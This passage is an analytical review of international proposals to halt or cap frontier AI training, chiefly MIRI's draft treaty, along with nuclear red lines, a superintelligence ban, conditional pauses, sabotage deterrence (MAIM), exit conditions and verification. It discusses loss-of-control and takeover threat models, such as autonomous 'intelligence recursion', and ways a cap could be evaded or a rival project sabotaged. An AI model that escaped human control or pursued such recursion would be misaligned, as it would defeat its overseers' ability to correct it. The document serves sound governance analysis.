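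The modest version is far easier to defend. Greminger's argument requires only a shared perception of threat, and he points out that states with very different views of the world have cooperated on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. But the modest version also does much less. Minimum safeguards might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but if Scher and colleagues are right about alignment, two countries with good safeguards and a hotline in regular use could still build something that neither can control. Even so, both camps could start with the same measures. Scher and colleagues see no political will for their full agreement and propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures.

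## A draft treaty to halt the path to superintelligence

The agreement at the end of those stages has 15 articles. Scher and colleagues drafted them all, with notes on the reasons for each rule and the older treaties it draws on. It is the fullest draft of a treaty for a halt so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released it in November 2025 and was still promoting it in May 2026, when it published a shortened version, MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

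The November draft had two forerunners. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research. The following month, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out with an accompanying treaty text, the complete *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The November draft keeps that treaty's structure, its numerical limits and much of its wording, and its biggest change is in who holds power.

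Both texts define superintelligence as an AI so far beyond humans that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system for that, so both add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove only how much computing power a developer used, not what the developer intended.

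### A council of two

An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, governs the agreement. It sets policy, provides the budget and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body. The Technical Body tracks chips, checks how owners use them and decides what research to restrict from day to day. In an emergency its head can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

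The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site within 24 hours, also need consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could presumably also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. Each still has its own intelligence service, the right to see everything the technical body learns, and the right to act alone if it finds credible evidence of a violation.

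The book's treaty spreads power much more widely:

| | Treaty published with the book | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Other members | One vote each in a yearly conference | No vote; the Council may invite some to its debates |
| Challenge inspections | Majority of the council | Consensus of the Council |
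| Mid-sized training runs | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector |
| Reports on declared runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the United States and China |
| Amendments | No member may object | Consensus of the Council |

Under the November draft, a French company wanting to train a mid-sized model would have to open its code and data to the technical body. It would then need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at its data center. France could propose amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and the two founding powers could rewrite the treaty for everyone.

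Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects how power in AI is distributed and that a small council can react quickly. They expect the council to grow and leave its eventual membership to negotiators. This is a fair account of what the United States and China might sign, since neither would easily accept a council that could outvote it on a technology with obvious military uses. But the halt has to include nearly every country, and the November draft gives the others little reason to regard it as theirs, so it has to rely more on rewards and pressure.

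Taiwan needs a separate arrangement, because the agreement depends on Taiwan's chip factories but Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty that China leads. The draft suggests modeling the arrangement on the one for nuclear oversight. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

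### The ceilings on training

The draft limits the total number of operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training them. Below 10²² operations, a developer may train a model without telling anyone. From 10²² to 10²⁴, the developer must report the run in advance, use only methods on an approved list and get permission. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, though the technical body can grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

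A lower ceiling of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. The lower ceiling would keep anyone from improving those models much. The definitions don't specify whether repeated runs on one model count together. If each run counts separately, a developer could split a large run into many small ones that need no approval, though monitors at a declared data center would probably notice.

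These ceilings are low. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 used 21 times the limit and Grok 4 about 500 times. Companies could keep running these models for customers but could not train successors at anywhere near that scale. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

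The ceiling is below current practice partly because better algorithms will allow developers to train more capable models under it. If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the ceiling about 15 months after R1. The technical body would test models trained in the monitored range and could lower the limits if those models were becoming too capable. Scher and colleagues call all their numbers guesses that need more study.

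They also concede that the plan relies on AI continuing to improve mainly through large training runs. Reasoning models, which get better answers by computing for longer on each question, were an early sign that this might change. The draft also lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they didn't clearly seem able to do much research toward superintelligence. That judgment already looks doubtful, given the share of its research that Anthropic now says AI completes. If existing models can do that much, the treaty would also have to police their use, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible.

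### Sixteen chips

A ceiling on training would be hard to enforce if people owned large numbers of unmonitored chips. The draft therefore requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be kept in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. The 16-chip limit is twice the one the book called clearly safe.

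A short calculation shows why Scher and colleagues chose a number of this size. The time a training run takes is

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilization)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the standard 16-bit precision. Utilization is the share of that speed a real training run achieves, and 50 percent is realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then do 8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. They reach 10²² operations in 1.25 million seconds, about two weeks, and 10²⁴ in about four years. The same assumptions give these times for larger groups:

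| H100s | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 16 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 9 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 22 hours |

Scher and colleagues give times half as long for 16 chips, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast. Their figures are safer to plan by, because the draft counts every operation in full even at the lower precision, so a cheat who trained in 8-bit would reach the limits that soon.

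Someone with 16 hidden chips could reach the monitored range within weeks but would need years to reach the banned level. This protection would weaken if research continued. With the computation needed falling to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, and 16 H100s could do that in under eight weeks. Someone could also link several hidden groups of chips over ordinary internet connections. To make that harder, the November draft adds a limit on the chips' combined memory.

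Owners would keep their chips under this rule. Large data centers would stay in place and host inspectors, while owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. The draft gives countries 120 days to find and gather every covered cluster, but Scher and colleagues' own timetable is slower. Authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years for the smallest. This delay matters less than it seems because the biggest clusters are easy to find and hold the vast majority of chips.

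Factories could continue making AI chips if inspectors tracked each chip from production onward, and the Council could cap yearly output to prevent stockpiling. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead. A country that wanted to break out of the treaty would then have to rebuild its chip industry, which might take a decade or more. They decided against it because the chips are useful and a milder plan is more politically feasible.

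The drawback is a short warning time. A government that threw the inspectors out of a site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the ceiling the same day. As far as anyone knows, superintelligence would take far more compute than the ceiling allows, and the same site would need nearly four months to match the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. Other governments would have about that long to persuade the violator to stop or force it to.

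### Forbidden research

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms gradually make any limit on chips less effective. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, remains legal. The book's treaty is much broader, since it covers any improvement in the efficiency of frontier methods and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

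The technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned kind. Each member would create an agency to warn researchers and punish violators. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do such research, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are few such researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies have a research staff of around 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical.

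A ban on publishing and teaching restricts speech, and it is unclear whether American courts would allow it. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the U.S. government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment. Until 1996 the government also used arms-export rules to restrict private work on encryption.

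These precedents show that governments do restrict research, but the nuclear case is an imperfect match for AI. Early work on the bomb took place inside a closed government project, whereas AI methods are published in papers and known to employees of private companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but they expect most researchers to obey the law, and they note that biologists voluntarily gave up certain genetic experiments after a conference at Asilomar in 1975. They would also pay researchers to do other work, as a program set up in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. They acknowledge that a small team using ordinary computers could still escape notice.

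On speech itself, they answer that a halt cannot work without the restriction, and the arithmetic on the 16 chips supports them. Anyone who finds such a restriction unacceptable therefore has an objection to any halt that must last more than a few years.

### Outsiders

Countries that stay out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, except in unusual cases. Selling them other modern chips would also require permission, under a definition broad enough to include the processors in phones and laptops. These countries could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though the draft's notes mention cutting that off too. A country that joins could own AI chips and, under inspection, manufacture them. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with chips in place of reactors.

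The rules for members would also change American policy toward China. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, which would undo many of the current American export controls. But transferring chipmaking machines would require the Council's consensus, so Washington would keep a veto over China's purchases of them. The research rules would also restrict work on better chip manufacturing, where China is behind. Beijing could well see the treaty as preserving its disadvantage in hardware, although the ceiling on training would make that disadvantage matter less.

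### Sanctions and, last, force

When one member suspects another of a violation, it raises the matter directly with that member, which has five days to explain. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the Council can order more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Countries can also apply visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council.

The draft's last resort is a "Protective Action." If a member has credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is working toward superintelligence or is about to, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data center. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It must also limit harm to civilians, and it may not use the attack to take territory or topple a government. Other members promise neither to retaliate nor to treat the attack as aggression.

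An attack of that kind could start a war. A non-member has not promised to refrain from retaliating, and a member may not feel bound by its promise after its data center has been attacked. The attacker also judges the evidence on its own, and the Council reviews the attack only afterward. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

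Scher and colleagues give three examples of governments using force to stop a weapons program: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, faced sanctions instead, which Scher and colleagues concede did not stop its program. These cases are a poor guide to how China would respond if American missiles hit a Chinese data center, or how the United States would respond if Chinese missiles hit an American one.

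They reply that the threat of force already backs many arms agreements, and that stating it openly strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty set limits on force. They also think data centers can usually be shut down with little harm to people nearby. Abecassis, a co-author, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and cites former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat.

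This reply depends on both governments believing in the threat. If leaders in Washington and Beijing think superintelligence would kill them too, they have little reason to cheat, and force would mostly be needed against smaller countries and rogue groups. If neither believes it, they will not sign. The danger arises if both sign and one later changes its mind, perhaps after an election or a change of leader. The article on force would then describe a conflict between two nuclear powers, and writing the rules down beforehand would be of limited help.

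### Joining in stages, and leaving

As an illustration of how governments might get there, Scher and colleagues describe six stages:

1. The two countries issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical systems.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and data centers, and warn each other before major training runs.
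3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking compliance.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for unemployment and other disruption.
6. The world builds superintelligence, with safeguards.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 resembles an early piece of the second stage. The stages have no dates, and the step from the second to the third is by far the largest, because neither country gives up any capability before then. Governments could begin some preparation without a treaty, such as locating AI chips and developing chips that report how their owners use them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) had already argued for building an "Off Switch", meaning the ability to halt dangerous AI work, and preparing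 for an international agreement.

The draft deliberately makes leaving difficult. A member must give 12 months' notice, compared with three in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and within that time must hand over or disable all its covered chips and its chipmaking machines. After leaving, it could still be a target of Protective Actions. A small country might comply, but a president who had just pulled the United States out of the agreement seems very unlikely to send the country's AI chips abroad, and nobody could safely force the United States to comply. The draft's notes therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, though both militaries would presumably strongly oppose them.

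The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a consensus that alignment methods work and strong controls on misuse, but these appear in their commentary, not in the articles. Under the articles, the limits stay until the Council loosens them, which requires the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the halt in place long after the other thought the problem was solved. A rival plan from July 2026, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would have the two countries agree to a "verified slowdown" lasting perhaps a decade instead of a complete stop.

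Scher and colleagues do not assume that their agreement would last long enough either. They expect that leaders may one day have to decide whether it is more dangerous to let a secret project build superintelligence first or to abandon the agreement and build it themselves.

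## Other proposals, from narrow red lines to a conditional pause

MIRI's draft would halt frontier training in every country that joined. Researchers and campaigners have made other proposals, most of them less demanding or less specific. They can be compared by what they limit, whom they bind, what triggers the limit, who enforces it and how it ends.

### Nuclear command and human control

The narrowest proposals cover only military uses of AI and place no limits on developers. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue between American and Chinese security experts that helps inform official talks. Two participants published recommendations in September 2026, which Reuters summarized in a Straits Times article, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

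Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's key infrastructure or its nuclear command system (the sensors, computers and communications that leaders use to detect an attack and give orders). Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would also forbid AI to decide on its own to use a nuclear weapon, and he wants protection for energy, finance and health care. Both worry that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and strike back before anyone knew what had happened. Jiang therefore proposes a military hotline, so that a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

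These rules would bind the two governments as soon as they agreed. Each would presumably police its own forces, and the rules would make sense for as long as both have nuclear weapons. They build on a principle that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, an American participant, suggested adding a similar mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command.

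Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since otherwise the two countries could use the same words for very different amounts of automation. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that states have no common understanding of that term or related ones such as "human-in-the-loop". When SIPRI (2026) compared how China, India and the United States are bringing AI into their nuclear forces, it had to rely on technical, media and industry reports because official positions are unclear. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, warns that in many systems nominally under human control, the person gives formal approval but has little real chance to intervene. A useful definition would therefore have to cover how much time and information that person gets.

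Kahl also thinks compliance would be hard to check, because software for cyberattacks can sit in both civilian and military networks, and an outside observer can barely tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. The hotline could be too slow for a crisis that lasts minutes. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

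Even so, neither government would lose much by making these pledges, such as the one to rule out attacks on nuclear command without a human order. Neither had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

### A ban on superintelligence

The best-known demand is much broader and vaguer. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a ban on building superintelligence, to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the statement in October 2025 and had more than 15,000 signatures that month. The count has since passed 71,000. The first signers included Hinton and Bengio but also the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent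 Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

The statement is a single sentence, so it leaves open who would enact the ban, whom it would bind and who would enforce it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, it works like drug approval, where a company has to show that a product is safe before selling it. But a regulator would have to decide before training whether a planned model would qualify as superintelligence. MIRI's draft avoids this difficulty by counting computing power instead.

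The condition about the public is also hard to apply, because the statement doesn't specify which public. In a U.S. poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result, since someone can want regulation and still want to win a race. Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI is sparse in most countries, so it would be hard to say when the Chinese public, for instance, had given its consent.

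ControlAI, another nonprofit, campaigns for the same end through governments. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues for a worldwide ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. In Canada, ControlAI asks the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, and lawmakers from several parties have endorsed the campaign. A middle power such as Canada could start these negotiations, but they could not succeed without the United States and China.

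An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), shows in more detail how such a ban might work. It would prohibit AI systems that exceed an agreed amount of computing power. Members would negotiate an international agency to enforce the cap, and would also protect whistleblowers and rehearse emergency plans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the draft's threshold as 10²¹ operations, which members would review at least once a year in Geneva. GPT-4 used about 21,000 times as much. A single H100 chip running at half its top speed would reach the threshold in 23 days, so a cap this low would affect ordinary university research. A related plan by Miotti and Akash Wasil would let one multinational consortium build models above 10²⁴ operations, which again raises the question of who would control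 the consortium.

Senator Sanders would go further in one respect, with a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this ban and a separate pause on advanced AI development. But like any pause by one country, an American law would not bind developers elsewhere, including those in China.

### A pause that waits for danger

Many governments might refuse to stop frontier AI development now but agree to stop it later if the danger became clear. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has designed a treaty for such governments. Scholefield and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes, such as CAISI and its British counterpart, set a level of training compute above which a model needs close oversight. The institutes would examine the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner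 workings, while accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management.

An institute could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a set level. Nuclear regulators already do something similar. The American regulator aims to keep a reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. If an institute found an unacceptable risk from a model's misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

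Otto Barten, one of the three co-authors, argued in a 2025 essay for the South China Morning Post that under such a treaty neither country would have to regulate alone, and nobody would have to agree on when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it's decades away could sign and expect the pause to stay unused. Barten also wants equal rules on computing power to replace American export controls, which would give Beijing something to gain.

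The treaty would still need to set a compute threshold for oversight. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Their own plan leaves the choice to the institutes. Current frontier models would exceed all of these thresholds, so the choice mainly determines how many smaller developers have to submit to audits.

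A bigger problem is that nobody can yet test a model and certify it as safe, as Britain's institute acknowledges. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, points out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably poses no biological threat, but one that passes may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He would prefer something like a randomized trial that measures whether amateurs succeed with AI help. Miotti and Wasil think developers should instead have to prove that their models are safe.

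The effect of an ambiguous test result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Training could continue if governments had to prove danger, but would stop if developers had to prove safety. With today's tests, most results would be ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues lean toward the stricter rule, since they want the institutes to be convinced that the risk is acceptable. Their conditional pause might therefore begin soon after the treaty took effect, and sceptics who signed expecting it to stay unused would feel cheated.

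The institutes testing the models would also have a conflict of interest. The deepest tests require security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. A Chinese institute would then decide whether DeepSeek has to pause, and an American one whether OpenAI does, each knowing that a harsh verdict helps the other country. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they leave final responsibility for enforcement with the states.

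### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the very abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because each country would suspect the other of secret work. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper also rejects an American crash program to build superintelligence first, because China would notice and respond.

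"Superintelligence Strategy" instead proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a rival that builds superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of it, and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Other states therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, and a government that understands this won't start one.

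States could escalate their attacks in steps, starting with spying and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Next would come open cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling, then missiles, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defense is impractical because nobody can protect a data center above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

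Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime described in "Superintelligence Strategy", a bid for dominance should provoke an attack, above all if it involves an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. It describes loss of control as "highly likely and the default" if people start such a process at full throttle. MAIM therefore constrains rival powers that can threaten one another, and they enforce it themselves without a signed agreement.

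Terrorists and small rogue states are harder to deter, so the second part of the strategy is nonproliferation. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track each chip's location, and have chips shut down if they leave an approved country. They would also guard model weights against theft and get companies to block dangerous requests. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, adds steps the United States and China could take together. Common safety guidelines would keep a terrorist blocked by one country's models from simply switching to the other's, and the two governments could share information about people who try. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the same exchange, agrees with acting against specific misuses but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI abilities because they could hold back developing countries.

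That disagreement would matter in any negotiation. Hendrycks and colleagues want China's help against terrorists. But their example of illegal chip trading is a company in Singapore that secretly sends chips to China, so Beijing would be helping to enforce controls aimed at itself.

Critics of MAIM mainly question whether it would be stable. Barnett and Scher write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. If a country had a 70 percent chance of detecting a secret project and a 70 percent chance of disabling one it detected, the project would still survive about half the time. A government that expected superintelligence to permanently settle the rivalry might accept those odds.

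*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that developers may get much better at resisting hackers. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable because a country might wrongly doubt that its rival would start a war over a data center.

Attackers would also have to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, though the same chips can serve chatbot customers or run AI systems that do research. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. They also want formal understandings that nobody will fortify data centers, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defenses. These additions are sensible, but they mean that deterrence also needs agreements and inspections, so it avoids fewer of the difficulties of a treaty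 than it first appears to.

The threat of sabotage probably limits what either country would dare to do openly, whether or not a strategy paper proposes it. But it is a poor substitute for an agreement, because the two sides would learn where the limits are by attacking each other.

### How an agreement ends

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect their standoff to last for decades, and most proposed treaties are also meant to end eventually. Whether and how a treaty should end depends on its aim. Letting an AI launch nuclear weapons by itself will still be a bad idea in 30 years, so a ban on it can run indefinitely, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. A limit on training that is meant to allow time for safety research needs some way to tell when the research has succeeded. A conditional treaty can stay in force, but it needs a way to end the pause on each model.

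Finke distinguishes two kinds of exit condition: a relaxation condition raises the limit by a step, and a termination condition ends the agreement. None of the comparable weapons and environmental treaties he reviewed lists the achievements that would end it. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. He grades seven exit conditions for a limit on training compute on four criteria: accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real risk), verifiability (whether everyone can tell that it has been met), sovereignty (whether states stay free to change their minds), and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used it successfully).

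| Way out | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
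| Conditions that members agree on later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgment, but there is a real trade-off between how easy a condition is to check and how closely it relates to safety. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safer, and developers could spend the last year preparing to restart. Progress in safety is what people care about, but experts disagree on how to measure it. People would also try to game any condition. Companies would work to satisfy its wording, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause AI incidents on purpose.

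Finke proposes a five-year limit during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. These must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If members can't agree on the conditions by then, the limit ends unless they agree to extend it by two years. A deadlock between Washington and Beijing would therefore lift the limit, whereas under MIRI's draft it would keep the halt in place. Finke's plan is easier to sign, but a government that fears AI more than it fears its rival would prefer MIRI's.

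The effect of a party leaving early depends on how many others remain. When North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, the other members stayed bound, and many of them still don't recognize the withdrawal. Japan's notice of withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty ended it for every member, because the treaty allowed any one member to end it that way. A U.S.-China agreement would be closer to the naval case, whatever its text said about withdrawal, because neither country would keep to the limits if the other left.

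The notice period then gives the other side a head start. Finke recommends four months, roughly the time taken by the fastest recorded buildout of a frontier data center, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips. Four months works less well for a break between the two leaders. Both already have large data centers and could prepare during those months, so the advantage would go to the country with more chips ready, which for now is the United States. China would have reason to ask for a longer period or for limits on stockpiles.

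Even if an agreement has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. He also assumes that members couldn't switch off each other's chips, so a great power would stay in mainly to protect its reputation.

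### A model that can automate AI research

The last column of the table shows what would likely happen under each proposal if a developer in either country were about to train a model that could do AI research without human researchers. Many of the fears behind these proposals begin with such a model.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who is bound | Trigger | Who enforces it | How it ends | Effect on the model |
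|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisson's and Jiang's red lines | Military uses of AI | The two governments | None; always in force | Each government | No natural end | None |
| Future of Life Institute statement | Superintelligence | Everyone, in principle | None; applies now | Unspecified | Scientific consensus and public support | Unclear |
| Miotti's 2023 draft | Training above a compute cap | Member states and their developers | Size of the training run | A planned international agency | Members review the cap each year | Stops it |
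| Conditional treaty | Models that auditors find too risky | Members, ideally including their militaries | An unacceptable risk | Member states, advised by safety institutes | The institute is satisfied | Delays it, may stop it |
| Sabotage deterrence | Bids for AI dominance | Any power that rivals can attack | A rival feels threatened | Rivals | Inspections replace threats | May stop it, if a rival notices |
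| Finke's compute cap | Size of training runs | NATO members and China | Size of the training run | Mostly reputation | Five years, or agreed conditions | Stops it if the run exceeds the cap |

The nuclear red lines have no effect on the training of a model, because training is not a military operation. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, takes up red lines that come closer to limiting it, from a 2024 meeting of scientists in Beijing. One of these is that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval, but the developer's own managers could give that approval. The essay also proposes testing models before release, but a model that does research inside the company may never be released.

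The ban on superintelligence has a similar gap. A model can replace AI researchers without outperforming all humans at essentially everything, so it might be legal under the institute's definition. It could also be the last thing a developer needs to build superintelligence. For the ban to work, lawmakers would have to define "development" to include building such a model.

Under the conditional treaty, the result depends on the auditors. The ability to develop AI is already among the dangerous capabilities that evaluators look for, so they would probably notice it. They would then have to decide whether to stop their own country's most valuable project, perhaps while hearing rumors of a similar project in the other country.

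Of these proposals, compute caps most clearly address a developer trying to automate research, as long as it needs a very large training run to do so. If it could automate research by running many copies of a model it already has, a cap on training would come too late. MIRI's draft would still forbid much of the research itself, and a rival might still attack the data center, but the other proposals would do little once such a model exists.

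## How each side could check that the other complies

A cap on compute restrains a government only if that government expects its rival to notice a violation. A country that secretly kept building stronger AI would get most of the benefit while everyone shared the risk of catastrophe, so each side has reason to suspect the other even if both want the cap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore plan for a government that would spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and perhaps billions more on hiding it.

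The checks also have to detect a violation before it is complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors and intelligence agencies together have a 10 percent chance of noticing a secret project in any given month. A project that needs three years has about a 2 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one that needs four months has a 66 percent chance. Checks can therefore help just by slowing a violation down. Scher and Thiergart want them to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

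Governments have accepted intrusive checks before when they were frightened enough. Finke notes that no international body had ever held as much control by voluntary agreement as the IAEA's nuclear inspectors. States granted that control in the same decade that President Kennedy put the odds of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. Scher and Thiergart assume similar fear, with a worldwide reaction like the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001.

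Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are, what the chips are doing, and what AI researchers are doing.

### Where the chips are

New chips are fairly easy to follow. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the special memory those chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it through packaging and shipping to a registered data center.

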